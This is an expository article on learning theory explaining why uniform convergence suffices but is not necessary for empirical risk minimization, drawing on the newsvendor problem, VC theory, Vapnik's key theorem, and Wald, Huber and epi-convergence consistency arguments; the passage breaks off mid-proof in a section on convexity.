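# Why uniform convergence is sufficient but not necessary for empirical risk minimization in stochastic optimization

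## Empirical risk minimization and why uniform convergence is enough

Stochastic optimization is the problem of choosing a decision whose loss depends on chance. The best decision has the lowest expected loss, but in most applications nobody knows the probability distribution needed to calculate it. The decision maker has only a sample, such as last year's demand or a few thousand patient records. The usual response is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which treats the sample as if it were the whole distribution and chooses the decision with the lowest average loss over the sample.

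People usually prove that ERM works, and determine how much data it needs, by proving uniform convergence, which means that the average cost over the sample is close to the expected cost for every possible decision at once. Uniform convergence is enough for ERM to succeed, but it is more than ERM needs, and even the proof that it is enough doesn't use its full strength.

### A stocking decision

Take a shop that orders x units of a perishable good before it knows the day's demand D. Each unit left over costs the shop h and each missed sale costs it b, so the day's cost is

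f(x; D) = b · max(D − x, 0) + h · max(x − D, 0).

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem. A shop that knew the distribution of demand could solve it by hand. One more unit saves b if demand exceeds x and costs h if it does not, so the shop should keep adding units until the probability that demand is at most x reaches b/(b + h). With b = 9 and h = 1, it should order the 90th percentile of demand.

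Besbes and Mouchtaki (2021), in *How Big Should Your Data Really Be?*, assume the shop lacks that knowledge and has only a record of demand on m past days. Under ERM, the shop then orders the same percentile of the record. For the 90th percentile and 20 past days, that is the 18th smallest demand. They calculated ERM's exact performance under the worst possible demand distribution and found that, for the 90th percentile, 71 days are enough to bring the expected cost within 10 percent of the optimum. The best previous general bound required 29,762 days. A proof that some sample size is enough can therefore overstate the sample size needed by a factor of about 400, and one cannot tell this from the proof alone.

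The same set-up covers far more than shops. Let x be a point in a domain X, which lies in d-dimensional space inside a ball of radius R around the origin. Let z be the random quantity and f(x; z) the loss. Two functions of x matter:

F(x) = E[f(x; z)], the population objective, and

F_S(x) = (1/m) · [f(x; z₁) + … + f(x; zₘ)], the empirical objective,

where S = (z₁, …, zₘ) is a sample of m independent draws. Write x* for a minimizer of F and x̂ for a minimizer of F_S. ERM outputs x̂. In stochastic programming the same method goes by the name of sample average approximation; Sridharan's thesis *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (2012) treats the two as one method that grew up in two fields. The measure of success is the excess risk F(x̂) − F(x*), the extra expected loss from acting on x̂ instead of x*. A guarantee for ERM bounds this excess by ε with probability at least 1 − δ over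 the draw of the sample.

### Why the law of large numbers does not settle the matter

Fix one decision x before looking at any data. Then F_S(x) is an average of m independent copies of f(x; z), and by the law of large numbers it tends to F(x). Hoeffding's inequality adds a rate. If the loss always lies between 0 and 1, then

P(|F_S(x) − F(x)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²).

With a thousand samples and ε = 0.05, the right-hand side is a little over 1 percent. We can't simply substitute x̂ into this bound, because x̂ depends on the same samples.

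That step fails because ERM chooses x̂ after the sample is drawn, based on its low average on that sample, so x̂ is not a fixed decision. Similarly, a fair coin tossed ten times has a 1 in 1,024 chance of landing heads every time. If 1,024 fair coins are each tossed ten times, the chance that at least one lands heads every time is about 63 percent. The coin with the best record will therefore probably have a perfect one, though it still has a one-half chance of landing heads on each later toss.

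Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, give an example in which the selection effect makes ERM no better than guessing. Points are drawn uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1, and a point's label is −1 if it lies below 0.5 and +1 otherwise. The decision is a rule for predicting labels, and a wrong prediction has loss 1. Every possible rule is allowed. One of them repeats the recorded label at each point of the sample and predicts +1 everywhere else. It makes no mistakes on the sample, so it minimizes F_S, but it is wrong half the time on new points. Hoeffding's inequality still holds for every rule chosen before the sample is drawn, but the set of candidates is so large that, for every sample, it contains a rule that fits only that sample.

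### The three-line proof

The obvious repair is to control all the candidates together. Uniform convergence means that the largest gap |F_S(x) − F(x)| over the whole domain tends to zero as the sample grows. Suppose that on some particular sample this gap is at most ε/2 everywhere. Then

F(x̂) ≤ F_S(x̂) + ε/2, since the gap at x̂ is at most ε/2,

F_S(x̂) + ε/2 ≤ F_S(x*) + ε/2, since x̂ minimizes F_S,

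F_S(x*) + ε/2 ≤ F(x*) + ε, since the gap at x* is at most ε/2.

The excess risk of x̂ is therefore at most ε. This argument does not depend on convexity, the dimension, or how ERM chooses among several minimizers.

The proof uses very little of its hypothesis, though, because it evaluates the gap only at x̂ and x*. It requires only that F_S not greatly underestimate the population objective at x̂ or greatly overestimate it at x*. Hoeffding's inequality gives the bound at x* because x* does not depend on the sample. The only difficult bound is the one at x̂, and the hypothesis covers the entire domain only because x̂ is not known in advance.

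### How many samples are enough

Turning this into a sample size requires a reason for F_S to be close to F at infinitely many points at once. The usual assumption is that the losses are Lipschitz, meaning each loss changes by at most a constant times the distance moved. We take the constant to be 1 (for a constant L, R becomes LR in what follows). Nearby points then have similar losses, so a finite set of points can stand in for the whole domain. *Stochastic Optimization and Data Science* (Avetisyan, Dvinskikh and colleagues, 2026) gives the following argument with explicit constants.

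Start by subtracting from each loss its value at x*. The difference f(x; z) − f(x*; z) lies between −2R and 2R, because no two points of the domain are more than 2R apart. Let G(x) stand for the sampling error of this difference:

G(x) = [F_S(x) − F_S(x*)] − [F(x) − F(x*)].

Next, build the finite set. Choose as many points of X as possible subject to any two of them being more than ρ = ε/8 apart. Every point of X then lies within ρ of a chosen one, since otherwise there would be room for another. A set with this property is a ρ-net. To count its points, put a ball of radius ρ/2 around each. The balls do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius R + ρ/2, so a comparison of volumes shows that their number N satisfies

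N ≤ (1 + 2R/ρ)^d = (1 + 16R/ε)^d.

At any single point y of the net, Hoeffding's inequality for a quantity that ranges over an interval of length 4R gives

P(|G(y)| > ε/4) ≤ 2 exp(−mε²/(128R²)).

The probability that this happens at one or more of the N points is at most the sum of the N probabilities. This step is the union bound. The sum is at most δ as soon as

m ≥ (128R²/ε²) · [d log(1 + 16R/ε) + log(2/δ)].

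We now extend the bound from the net to the rest of the domain. Moving from a net point to a point within distance ρ changes F_S and F by at most ρ each, so it changes G by at most 2ρ = ε/4. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, |G(x)| is at most ε/2 for every x in the domain.

On such a sample F(x̂) − F(x*) ≤ F_S(x̂) − F_S(x*) + ε/2 ≤ ε/2, which is half the target. The same inequality shows that any point whose empirical loss is within ε/2 of the minimum has excess risk at most ε. This is useful in practice because numerical solvers stop before they reach the exact minimum.

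Up to logarithmic factors, the sample size is of order R²d/ε². The factor 1/ε² comes from Hoeffding's inequality, and the factor d comes from the size of the net, whose logarithm grows in proportion to the dimension. For a domain of radius 1 in ten dimensions, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 700,000 samples. Raising the dimension to twenty nearly doubles this number, while cutting the failure probability δ by a factor of 100 adds only about 8 percent to it.

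These constants are too crude for planning a study, but the rate is standard. *Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2009) called this route the standard approach to showing that a problem is learnable. *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Feldman, 2016) quotes the bound with a logarithmic factor much like the one above. The logarithm that multiplies d comes only from using a single net in the proof. *Sample Complexity of Stochastic Optimization with Integer Variables* (Cheng, Molinaro and colleagues, 2026) combines approximations at many scales to reduce the sample size to order R²(d + log(1/δ))/ε².

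The argument does not use convexity, so the bound holds for Lipschitz losses with any number of local minima. It also does not use the shape of F. It controls the error to within ε/4 at every net point, whether the point is next to x* or has a very high expected loss. This looks wasteful, since ERM is unlikely to choose a point with very high expected loss.

### Three sample complexities

Whether the waste is real depends on how three sample complexities compare. Each is defined for a fixed family of distributions, accuracy ε and failure probability δ, as the smallest sample size that works for every distribution in the family, or infinity if no finite size does.

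- m_UC(ε, δ), for uniform convergence, is the smallest m at which |F_S(x) − F(x)| ≤ ε holds for all x simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ.
- m_ERM(ε, δ), for ERM, is the smallest m at which the empirical minimizer has excess risk at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.
- m_best(ε, δ) is the smallest m at which some algorithm, free to process the sample in any way it likes, returns a point of X with excess risk at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

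They satisfy

m_best(ε, δ) ≤ m_ERM(ε, δ) ≤ m_UC(ε/2, δ).

The left inequality holds because ERM is itself one of the algorithms that m_best ranges over. The right one is the three-line proof.

F_S may have many minimizers, some good and some bad. In defining m_ERM, Feldman counts a sample size as enough only if every minimizer succeeds, so the guarantee doesn't depend on which one the solver returns. But bad tie-breaking is not the only reason ERM can fail, at least for one range of sample sizes. *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Burla and Livni, 2026) gives a problem with convex losses where, at a sample size proportional to the dimension, learning is possible but F_S is likely to have a single minimizer that fits the sample and does badly on F. So the left inequality can be strict even without ties.

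The right inequality can also be strict, meaning that ERM can need fewer samples than uniform convergence. There is a trivial way to show this and an interesting one, and the trivial one has to be dealt with first.

### A random constant, and how to remove it

If we add to every loss a random number c(z) that does not depend on x, the empirical objective F_S and the population objective F each shift by an amount that is the same for all x, so their minimizers do not change. But the gap between F_S and F now includes the sampling error of the average of c(z), which can be arbitrarily large.

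Cheng and colleagues use the simplest version, in which the loss is the same at every x. It equals M with probability p and zero with probability 1 − p, so F equals pM everywhere. For any sample size m, we can choose p small enough that all m draws are zero with probability greater than δ, and then choose M larger than ε/p. With probability greater than δ, F_S is then zero everywhere while F exceeds ε everywhere. No finite m works for all choices of p and M, so m_UC is infinite. ERM still always succeeds, because every point of the domain is optimal.

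Ordinary cost functions contain such constants. The shop could measure its cost by its losses from misjudged orders (the mismatch cost), as above, or by its negative profit. Besbes and Rieger (2026), in *Beyond Expected Profit*, write the second as the first minus bD and note that both have the same optimal order when the aim is to minimize the average. The term bD depends on demand and not on the order. Suppose demand is usually around 100 units, the shelf holds at most 200, and one day in 10,000 brings a freak order for ten million units. With b = 9, the freak day adds between 8,999.82 and 9,000 to the expected mismatch cost, depending on x. A record of 100 days misses it with probability 99 percent, and F_S is then too low by about 9,000 at every x. Only the variation of 0.18 between orders matters for choosing x. Negative profit avoids this problem because it always lies between −bx and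 hx, whatever the demand.

The remedy is to subtract from each loss its value at a fixed reference point and compare the differences. Cheng and colleagues take the origin as reference. Anchored uniform convergence then means that

|[F_S(x) − F_S(0)] − [F(x) − F(0)]|

tends to zero uniformly over the domain. In the shop's case the reference is an order of zero units, whose mismatch cost is bD, so negative profit is exactly the anchored form of mismatch cost. The covering proof did the same thing when it subtracted the loss at x*. Without that step, or some other control of the losses at one point, the random constant would be a counterexample to the covering bound, a condition that textbook statements of it sometimes leave unspoken. The choice of reference point hardly matters, since moving it can at most double the largest error.

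Anchored uniform convergence is still sufficient for ERM. The three-line proof works unchanged because the constants cancel, and the ordering of the sample complexities still holds with the anchored version replacing m_UC on the right. Anchoring also removes infinite values of m_UC that come from constants alone. Any remaining gap between uniform convergence and ERM must come from errors that vary across the domain, and such errors could in principle have misled ERM.

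### What ERM needs on a given sample

A point is bad if its excess risk exceeds ε. ERM succeeds on a sample S, whichever minimizer it returns, exactly when every bad point has a strictly higher empirical loss F_S than some other point.

Uniform convergence requires more accuracy than ERM needs. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the expected loss at a point x is 10 above the minimum. The three-line proof assumes that F_S is within 0.05 of the expected loss at x. For ERM, F_S may overestimate the loss at x by any amount. F_S may also underestimate that loss by nearly 10 and still be larger at x than at x*, provided it is about right at x*.

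Sridharan describes an extreme case in which any collection of candidates is extended by one whose loss is lower than that of all the others for every value of z. ERM correctly picks the added candidate on every sample, even though the empirical averages of the other candidates may be far from their expectations. Anchoring does not remove these errors, because they differ from one candidate to the next. ERM succeeds because its choice depends on the order of the values of F_S, and errors in those values matter only when they are large enough to give a bad candidate the lowest value.

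## Theorems that made uniform convergence look necessary

For decades, learning theorists treated uniform convergence as necessary for learning, not just as a convenient way to prove that ERM works. This was reasonable because the theory began with classification, where no algorithm can learn a problem without uniform convergence. The corresponding theorem for general stochastic optimization is weaker than it looks, because it depends on a special definition of success.

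### Counting the rules a sample can tell apart

In binary classification, z is a pair (u, y) of a point u and its label y, which is +1 or −1. The decision is a rule h that predicts a label for every point, and the domain is a class H of such rules. With a loss of 1 for each wrong prediction, F(h) is the probability that h errs on a new point, and F_S(h) is the fraction of the sample on which it errs.

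H usually contains infinitely many rules, so we need a finite substitute for it before we can apply the union bound, as we did for Lipschitz losses. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, counted the different ways H can label a sample, since two rules that label every sample point alike have the same empirical loss. Let Π(r) be the largest number of different labellings that H produces on any r points. Π(r) is 2^r if H contains every possible rule, but only r + 1 if H contains just the rules that predict −1 below some threshold on the line and +1 above it, because each labelling depends only on where the threshold falls among the r points.

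Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that either Π(r) = 2^r for every r, or Π grows at most polynomially, with Π(r) ≤ r^n + 1, where n is the smallest r for which Π(r) < 2^r. In later terminology, H shatters a set of points if it produces every labelling of them, and the VC dimension of H is the size of the largest set it shatters. The VC dimension is n − 1 in the polynomial case and infinite if H shatters arbitrarily large sets. Threshold rules have VC dimension 1.

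The count alone does not control F(h), since two rules can agree on the sample and differ everywhere else. Vapnik and Chervonenkis got around this with a second, imaginary sample of the same size. If F_S(h) is more than ε away from F(h) for some rule, then with probability at least one half that rule's error rates on the two samples differ by more than ε/2. On the 2m points together, H produces at most Π(2m) labellings. For any one of them, a random split of the points into two halves rarely gives very different error rates. Adding up the probabilities gives, for m ≥ 2/ε²,

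P(|F_S(h) − F(h)| > ε for some h in H) ≤ 4 Π(2m) exp(−ε²m/8).

When the VC dimension is finite, Π(2m) grows only polynomially, so the decaying exponential drives the bound to zero at a rate that does not depend on the distribution. For threshold rules with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 11,600 samples are enough.

### When the VC dimension is infinite

Now suppose H has infinite VC dimension, so that for any sample size m it shatters some set of 2m points. Let u be uniform over those points, and let some rule in H supply the labels. A sample of m draws leaves at least m of the points unseen. Because H shatters the set, it contains a rule that matches every label in the sample and gets every unseen point wrong. ERM may well return this rule, since its empirical risk F_S is 0. Its true risk F is at least 1/2, so uniform convergence fails.

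Every other algorithm has the same problem. If a fair coin decides the label of each of the 2m points, some rule in H fits the labels perfectly whatever the outcome. The sample contains no information about the unseen labels, so any algorithm gets each of them wrong with probability 1/2. The unseen points carry at least half of the probability, so the average error is at least 1/4. Some labelling therefore gives an expected error of at least 1/4, even though the best rule in H makes no errors. Since the error never exceeds 1, it is above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. This holds for every m, so m_best(1/8, δ) is infinite for any δ below 1/7.

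A finite VC dimension gives uniform convergence, uniform convergence makes ERM work, ERM working means that some algorithm works, and if some algorithm works, the VC dimension is finite. The four conditions are therefore equivalent. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) proved that a finite VC dimension is necessary and sufficient for learning when some rule in H labels every point correctly. The coin-tossing argument uses only labels that some rule in H predicts perfectly, so allowing noisy labels doesn't change the conclusion.

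The equivalence determines whether a finite sample is enough, but not how large it must be. In one of Blumer and colleagues' examples, a learner must work out what counts as a "medium build" in men, and the true answer is a rectangle in the plane of weight and height (150 to 185 pounds, 5'4" to 6'0"). Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes have VC dimension 4. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the general bound for that dimension is about 2,250 samples, and it holds whichever rectangle the learner chooses among those that fit the data. If the learner always chooses the smallest rectangle around the positive examples, a direct argument shows that 176 samples are enough. The smallest rectangle can err only in the margin between itself and the true one, so the sample only needs a point in each of four strips along the true rectangle's sides.

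When H contains a perfect rule, learning can also take fewer samples than uniform convergence. The general bound for learning grows like 1/ε, up to a logarithmic factor, but uniform convergence needs order 1/ε² samples if H contains a rule that errs half the time, because that rule's empirical loss on m samples fluctuates by about 1/√m.

### The same equivalence for regression

When rules predict numbers instead of labels, counting labellings no longer works, because a class can produce infinitely many different predictions on a single point. Most of those differences are too small to matter, so the fat-shattering dimension ignores differences below a scale set by γ. A class of functions with values between 0 and 1 shatters a set of points at scale γ if each point u in the set has a level s(u) such that, for every subset, some function in the class is at least s(u) + γ at each point u in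 the subset and at most s(u) − γ at each remaining point. The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is the size of the largest set the class shatters at that scale.

Alon, Ben-David and colleagues proved in *Scale-sensitive Dimensions, Uniform Convergence, and Learnability* (1997) that averages converge to expectations uniformly over the class, for all distributions at once, exactly when this dimension is finite at every γ > 0. If the dimension is infinite at a particular γ, more data cannot reliably bring the largest gap between average and expectation below γ. If it is finite there, the gap eventually falls below a constant times γ, and their proof gives a constant of at most 24.

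Their example, the class of all functions on the positive integers with 0 ≤ f(u) ≤ e^(−u), shows why the margin γ is essential. At γ = 0.01, only the integers 1, 2 and 3 leave room for functions to go γ above and γ below a fixed level, so the dimension is 3. The dimension is finite for every positive γ, and uniform convergence holds. Without the margin, the class shatters sets of any size and the dimension is infinite.

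Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues recount in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (2010) that a regression problem with squared loss is again learnable if and only if uniform convergence holds. So the equivalence held for the two problems that learning theorists cared about most.

### The case Vapnik called trivial

Classification and regression are special cases of what Vapnik (1999), in *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*, calls the general setting of the learning problem, in which f(x; z) can be any loss. This is the same problem as stochastic optimization. Vapnik wanted a necessary and sufficient condition for ERM to work in this setting, and first had to deal with the extreme case described earlier, in which we add to any class a dominating decision, whose loss is lower than all the others for every z.

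If we add a decision x₀ with loss −1 for every z to the class of all classification rules, ERM correctly picks x₀ after one observation, so m_ERM is 1. But the domain still contains rules that memorize the sample, and their empirical loss stays far below their expected loss, so m_UC(ε, δ) is infinite for small ε and δ.

Within classification this cannot happen. A dominating rule would have to be right about both (u, +1) and (u, −1), and no rule is.

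Vapnik objected to such cases because they depend on whether the class contains one particular function. A theory of ERM that covered them would require checking the individual functions in every class, whereas he wanted a condition on the richness of the class as a whole, such as finite VC dimension. He therefore changed the definition of success to exclude these cases.

### Strict consistency

ERM is consistent, in the ordinary sense, if F(x̂) tends to the minimum of F as the sample grows. (Vapnik's version also asks that F_S(x̂) tend to the same value.) Strict consistency, which Vapnik also calls nontrivial consistency, requires that for every number c for which some x has F(x) ≥ c,

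inf { F_S(x) : F(x) ≥ c } → inf { F(x) : F(x) ≥ c } in probability.

For every c, if we remove all decisions whose expected loss is below c, the smallest empirical loss among the remaining decisions must still approach their smallest expected loss.

The dominating decision no longer helps. In the earlier memorizing example, where the true label changes at 0.5, a cut at c = 1/4 removes x₀ and all the good rules. The smallest expected loss among the remaining rules is 1/4, but the smallest empirical loss is zero on every sample because the memorizing rule remains.

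Strict consistency implies ordinary consistency, and the proof uses only c = min F + ε. On a large sample, every decision with excess risk of at least ε has an empirical loss of nearly min F + ε or more, while F_S(x*) is close to min F by the law of large numbers. ERM therefore returns a decision with excess risk below ε. Strict consistency also requires the same condition to hold at every higher value of c, although the consistency of ERM doesn't depend on it.

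### The key theorem

Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1989 what Vapnik calls the key theorem of learning theory. Fix one distribution, and suppose that F lies between two finite numbers A and B. Then ERM is strictly consistent if and only if, for every ε > 0,

P(F(x) − F_S(x) > ε for some x) → 0.

This is one-sided uniform convergence. It rules out decisions that look much better on the sample than they are, but allows decisions that look much worse than they are. The restriction makes sense because, as Vapnik observes, nobody using ERM cares whether maximizing F_S would also maximize F.

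One-sided uniform convergence is enough for strict consistency. For any cut c, consider the decisions whose expected loss is at least c, and let v be the smallest of their expected losses. On a large sample, no decision's empirical loss is more than ε below its expected loss, so all of these decisions have an empirical loss of at least v − ε. The upper bound needs only one of them, chosen before the sample, whose expected loss is within ε of v. By the law of large numbers, its empirical loss is below v + 2ε once the sample is large enough. The smallest empirical loss among these decisions is therefore within 2ε of v.

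For the converse, place cuts from A up to B at intervals of ε/2. There are finitely many, so on a large sample the condition in the definition holds at all of them simultaneously, to within ε/2. Take any decision x and let c be the highest cut that does not exceed F(x). Since x survives this cut, F_S(x) ≥ c − ε/2. Since F(x) < c + ε/2, we get F_S(x) > F(x) − ε. This holds for every x in the domain, which is one-sided uniform convergence.

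The proof of the converse is short because strict consistency is already close to the conclusion. It requires the minimum of F_S to be right among decisions with expected loss at least c, for every c, which amounts to requiring that F_S not fall far below F at any decision. If on every sample some decision with an expected loss of 10 has an empirical loss of 5, strict consistency fails at c = 10, even when the minimum of F is 0 and ERM never selects that decision.

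### One class, two distributions

The theorem concerns one distribution at a time, whereas the VC dimension concerns all distributions together. Kulkarni (1989), in *On Metric Entropy, Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension, and Learnability for a Class of Distributions*, makes the same distinction for classification, between the distribution-free result of Blumer and colleagues and Benedek and Itai's separate characterization of learning under a fixed distribution.

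Let the points again be uniform between 0 and 1, and let H contain every rule that predicts +1 on some finite set of points and −1 everywhere else. This class shatters every finite set. Suppose first that every label is −1. Each rule then errs with probability zero, because a finite set has probability zero. But the rule that predicts +1 exactly on the sample points is wrong about all of them, so its empirical loss is 1. The gap between empirical and true loss is therefore as large as possible at every sample size, and two-sided uniform convergence fails. One-sided uniform convergence holds, since no rule's empirical loss is below its true loss, and ERM succeeds.

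If every label is +1 instead, each rule errs with probability one, but the rule built on the sample points makes no mistakes on the sample. One-sided uniform convergence therefore fails too, and so does strict consistency. ERM still has zero excess risk because all the rules have the same risk. This degenerate example shows that, for a fixed distribution, ERM can reach the minimum risk without one-sided uniform convergence, even in classification.

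Vapnik and Chervonenkis had already given an exact criterion for two-sided uniform convergence under a fixed distribution in 1971. Uniform convergence holds if and only if the average logarithm of the number of labellings that H produces on a random sample of size m, divided by m, tends to zero as m grows. If it does not, a later theorem in Vapnik's book shows that there is a region of positive probability where H can produce any labels on the sample points that fall there. Vapnik compares such a class to a theory that is unfalsifiable in Karl Popper's sense, since no data from that region could contradict it.

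### Three claims under one name

"Uniform convergence is necessary" can mean three different things. The key theorem shows that, for each fixed distribution, one-sided uniform convergence is necessary for strict consistency. VC theory shows that uniform convergence is necessary for any algorithm to learn in classification if the guarantee must hold for all distributions, and there is a counterpart for regression. The third meaning, that ERM cannot reach the minimum of F without uniform convergence, is false for stochastic optimization in general, as the dominating decision shows.

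Loose wording in the literature made the claims easy to confuse. Vapnik defines nontrivial consistency, then calls it "consistency" for the rest of the chapter. He concludes from the key theorem that any analysis of ERM must be a "worst case analysis" and that hopes for a theory of real cases are in vain, but this follows only for strict consistency. In their introduction to classification, von Luxburg and Schölkopf give two-sided uniform convergence as necessary and sufficient for the consistency of ERM, also without the word "strict". That is correct for guarantees over all distributions, but the finite-set rules contradict it for a single distribution. By 2012, Sridharan's *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* described the necessity of uniform convergence for learning as "folklore".

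The folklore also has exceptions that are less trivial than the dominating decision. Strict consistency excludes every problem in which some bad decision keeps looking much better than it is, even if ERM would never choose it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found a convex problem of this kind with no dominating decision, in which ERM is consistent but not strictly consistent.

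## Limit theorems that need convergence only near the solution

Since the 1940s, statisticians have proved that ERM works on unbounded domains, where uniform convergence often fails completely. The simplest case is estimating a mean. Let z be a random number with mean θ and variance 1, let the loss be f(x; z) = (x − z)², and let x be any real number. Then F(x) = (x − θ)² + 1, and ERM returns the sample average z̄. After anchoring at zero, the sampling error at x is

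[F_S(x) − F_S(0)] − [F(x) − F(0)] = 2x(θ − z̄).

Unless z̄ equals θ, this error grows without bound as x moves away from zero. Anchored uniform convergence therefore fails at every sample size, even though z̄ converges to θ by the law of large numbers. Vapnik's one-sided condition also fails, but this doesn't contradict his key theorem, because that theorem assumes F is bounded.

In this literature, ERM is "consistent" if x̂ itself converges to x* as m grows, either with probability one or in probability. If F has several minimizers, the distance from x̂ to the nearest one must tend to zero. This kind of consistency is defined for one fixed distribution and does not specify a rate of convergence.

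### Far from the solution, a lower bound is enough

Abraham Wald's 1949 consistency proof concerned maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter that makes the observed data most probable. This is ERM with loss f(x; z) = −log p(x; z), where p(x; z) is the probability density of z under parameter x. As Avetisyan and colleagues explain, if the data come from the density with parameter x*, then F(x) − F(x*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two densities. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when the densities agree, so x* is the unique minimizer of F if different parameters give different distributions.

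Wald's method rules out a whole region of bad points with a single use of the law of large numbers. For a region B of the domain, let

f_B(z) = inf { f(x; z) : x in B }

be the lowest loss that any point of B has at z. At every point of B, the empirical objective is at least the average of f_B(z₁), …, f_B(zₘ). That average converges to E[f_B(z)], since f_B(z) is a single random variable that doesn't depend on x. If E[f_B(z)] is greater than F(x*), then on a large sample F_S is higher everywhere in B than it is at x*, and ERM cannot return a point of B.

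The remaining task is to cover everything outside a small ball around x* with finitely many such regions. If the loss is continuous and has an integrable lower bound near another point x, then E[f_B(z)] rises toward F(x) as the ball B around x shrinks. Since F(x) exceeds F(x*), a small enough ball qualifies. Finitely many of these balls cover any closed and bounded part of the domain that excludes the ball around x*. All points beyond some large distance r form one last region, for which Wald had to assume that p(x; z) tends to zero as x goes to infinity.

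In the example of the mean, suppose z is normal with θ = 0, and let B be all points with |x| ≥ 3. The minimum of F is 1, while E[f_B(z)] is about 5.2. So on a large sample, F_S is above 5 everywhere in B and close to 1 at x = 0. The proof requires no other fact about B, even though the gap between F_S and F is unbounded there.

In 1967, Peter Huber extended the argument to cases where F may be infinite. One example is the loss |x − z|, whose empirical minimizer is the sample median, when z has a Cauchy distribution, with tails so heavy that E|z| is infinite. Huber first subtracts a function of z alone from the loss. Subtracting |z|, the loss at x = 0, leaves a difference that lies between −|x| and |x|, so its expectation is finite.

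Wald's treatment of the far region still breaks down. Whenever |z| ≥ r, the lowest value of |x − z| − |z| over |x| ≥ r is −|z|, and these values drag the expectation down to minus infinity. Huber's remedy is to divide by a function of x. For the median, the ratio

(|x − z| − |z|) / (|x| + 1)

always lies between −1 and 1, and for fixed z it tends to 1 as x goes to infinity. Its infimum over |x| ≥ r therefore has expectation above 1/2 once r is large enough. By the law of large numbers, on a large sample

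F_S(x) − F_S(0) ≥ (|x| + 1)/2 for every x with |x| ≥ r,

so every such x has a higher empirical loss than zero does. Meanwhile the anchored gap between F_S and F grows like log |x| on every sample.

### Epi-convergence

Huber assumed an open domain, which excludes most constrained problems because their solutions often lie on the boundary. Dupacova and Wets (1986), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Statistical Estimators and Optimal Solutions for Stochastic Optimization Problems*, objected that this assumption is unnatural in statistics as well as in stochastic programming. They report that in factor analysis, which explains many observed variables by a few hidden ones, about a third of data sets give a variance estimate of zero or less unless the fit is constrained.

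Their theorem relies on epi-convergence. A sequence of functions g_m epi-converges to g if two inequalities hold at every point x:

- Lower inequality: lim inf g_m(x_m) ≥ g(x) for every sequence x_m that converges to x.
- Upper inequality: lim sup g_m(x_m) ≤ g(x) for at least one sequence x_m that converges to x.

The lower inequality prevents g_m from dipping below g near x, however x_m approaches x. The upper inequality only has to hold for one sequence x_m converging to x, so narrow upward spikes in g_m do not prevent epi-convergence. *Consistency of Minimizers and the SLLN for Stochastic Programs* (Artstein and Wets, 1995) describes epi-convergence as a one-sided version of uniform convergence. The name comes from the epigraph of a function, the set of points on or above its graph, because epi-convergence amounts to convergence of these sets.

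Suppose x̂_m minimizes g_m, and the points x̂_m converge to some x̄. Let y be any other point, and let y_m be a sequence that satisfies the upper inequality at y. Then

g(x̄) ≤ lim inf g_m(x̂_m), by the lower inequality at x̄,

lim inf g_m(x̂_m) ≤ lim sup g_m(y_m), since x̂_m minimizes g_m,

lim sup g_m(y_m) ≤ g(y), by the choice of y_m.

So g(x̄) ≤ g(y) for every y, and x̄ minimizes g. The same reasoning works if only a subsequence of the x̂_m converges.

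Artstein and Wets proved that F_S epi-converges to F with probability one if each loss is lower semicontinuous and the losses have an integrable lower bound around each point. Lower semicontinuity means that a loss's value at a point never exceeds the limit of its values along any sequence approaching that point. The losses need no upper bound and may be infinite, which is how stochastic programmers encode constraints. Lachout and colleagues (2005) chose epi-convergence because a uniform law of large numbers can be hard to prove when the draws depend on one another in complicated ways.

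### How a minimizer can escape to infinity

Epi-convergence does not guarantee that the minimizers converge. Dupacova and Wets therefore assume that some compact set contains a minimizer of F_S for every m and exactly one minimizer of F. Because the set is compact, every subsequence of the chosen minimizers has a further subsequence that converges. Its limit must be x*, so the whole sequence converges to x*.

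An example by Artstein and Wets shows what can happen without the compact set. Let z be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the decisions be 0, 1, 2 and so on. Decision 0 always has loss 0. For each j from 2 upward, divide the interval into j² equal pieces and assign a separate decision to each choice of j pieces, which makes 6 decisions for j = 2 and 84 for j = 3. Each of these decisions has loss −1 if z falls in one of its pieces and 2 otherwise. Its pieces cover 1/j of the interval, so its expected loss is 2 − 3/j, which is at least 1/2. Decision 0 is therefore the unique minimizer of F.

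Any m ≥ 2 samples fall in at most m of the m² pieces for j = m, so some decision covers all of them and has an empirical loss of −1, the lowest possible. For every fixed decision with pieces, a sample eventually falls outside those pieces, so the empirical minimizers tend to infinity and their expected loss tends to 2.

F_S nevertheless epi-converges to F. A convergent sequence of integers is eventually constant, so both inequalities for epi-convergence reduce to the law of large numbers at each decision. Checking the conditions of Wald's argument would have revealed the problem, because the lowest loss beyond any distance r is −1 for every z.

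Artstein and Wets then modified the example to make the domain compact. They placed the decisions 1, 2, 3, … at the points 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, which accumulate at 0, and replaced the loss −1 by 1 and the loss 2 by 0. On every sample, F_S now equals 1 at points arbitrarily close to 0 where F is nearly zero, so uniform convergence fails in every neighborhood of x* = 0. But F_S overestimates F at these points, and the empirical minimizers still converge to 0.

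### What convexity adds

If the losses are convex and the dimension is finite, the law of large numbers at individual points is enough to control F_S near x* and keep its minimizers there. *Asymptotics for minimisers of convex processes* (Hjort and Pollard, 2011, first circulated in 1993) derives this from two short lemmas.

Their first lemma is a classical fact. If convex functions converge at every point of an open convex set, they converge uniformly on each compact subset of it. To see why, take a box K inside a slightly larger box K′ where F is finite. F_S converges at all 2^d corners of K′, so on a large sample it is below some number M at every corner, and by convexity it is below M throughout K′. It cannot be very low either. The center c of K′ is the midpoint between x and its mirror image 2c − x, so convexity gives

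F_S(x) ≥ 2F_S(c) − F_S(2c − x) ≥ 2F_S(c) − M.

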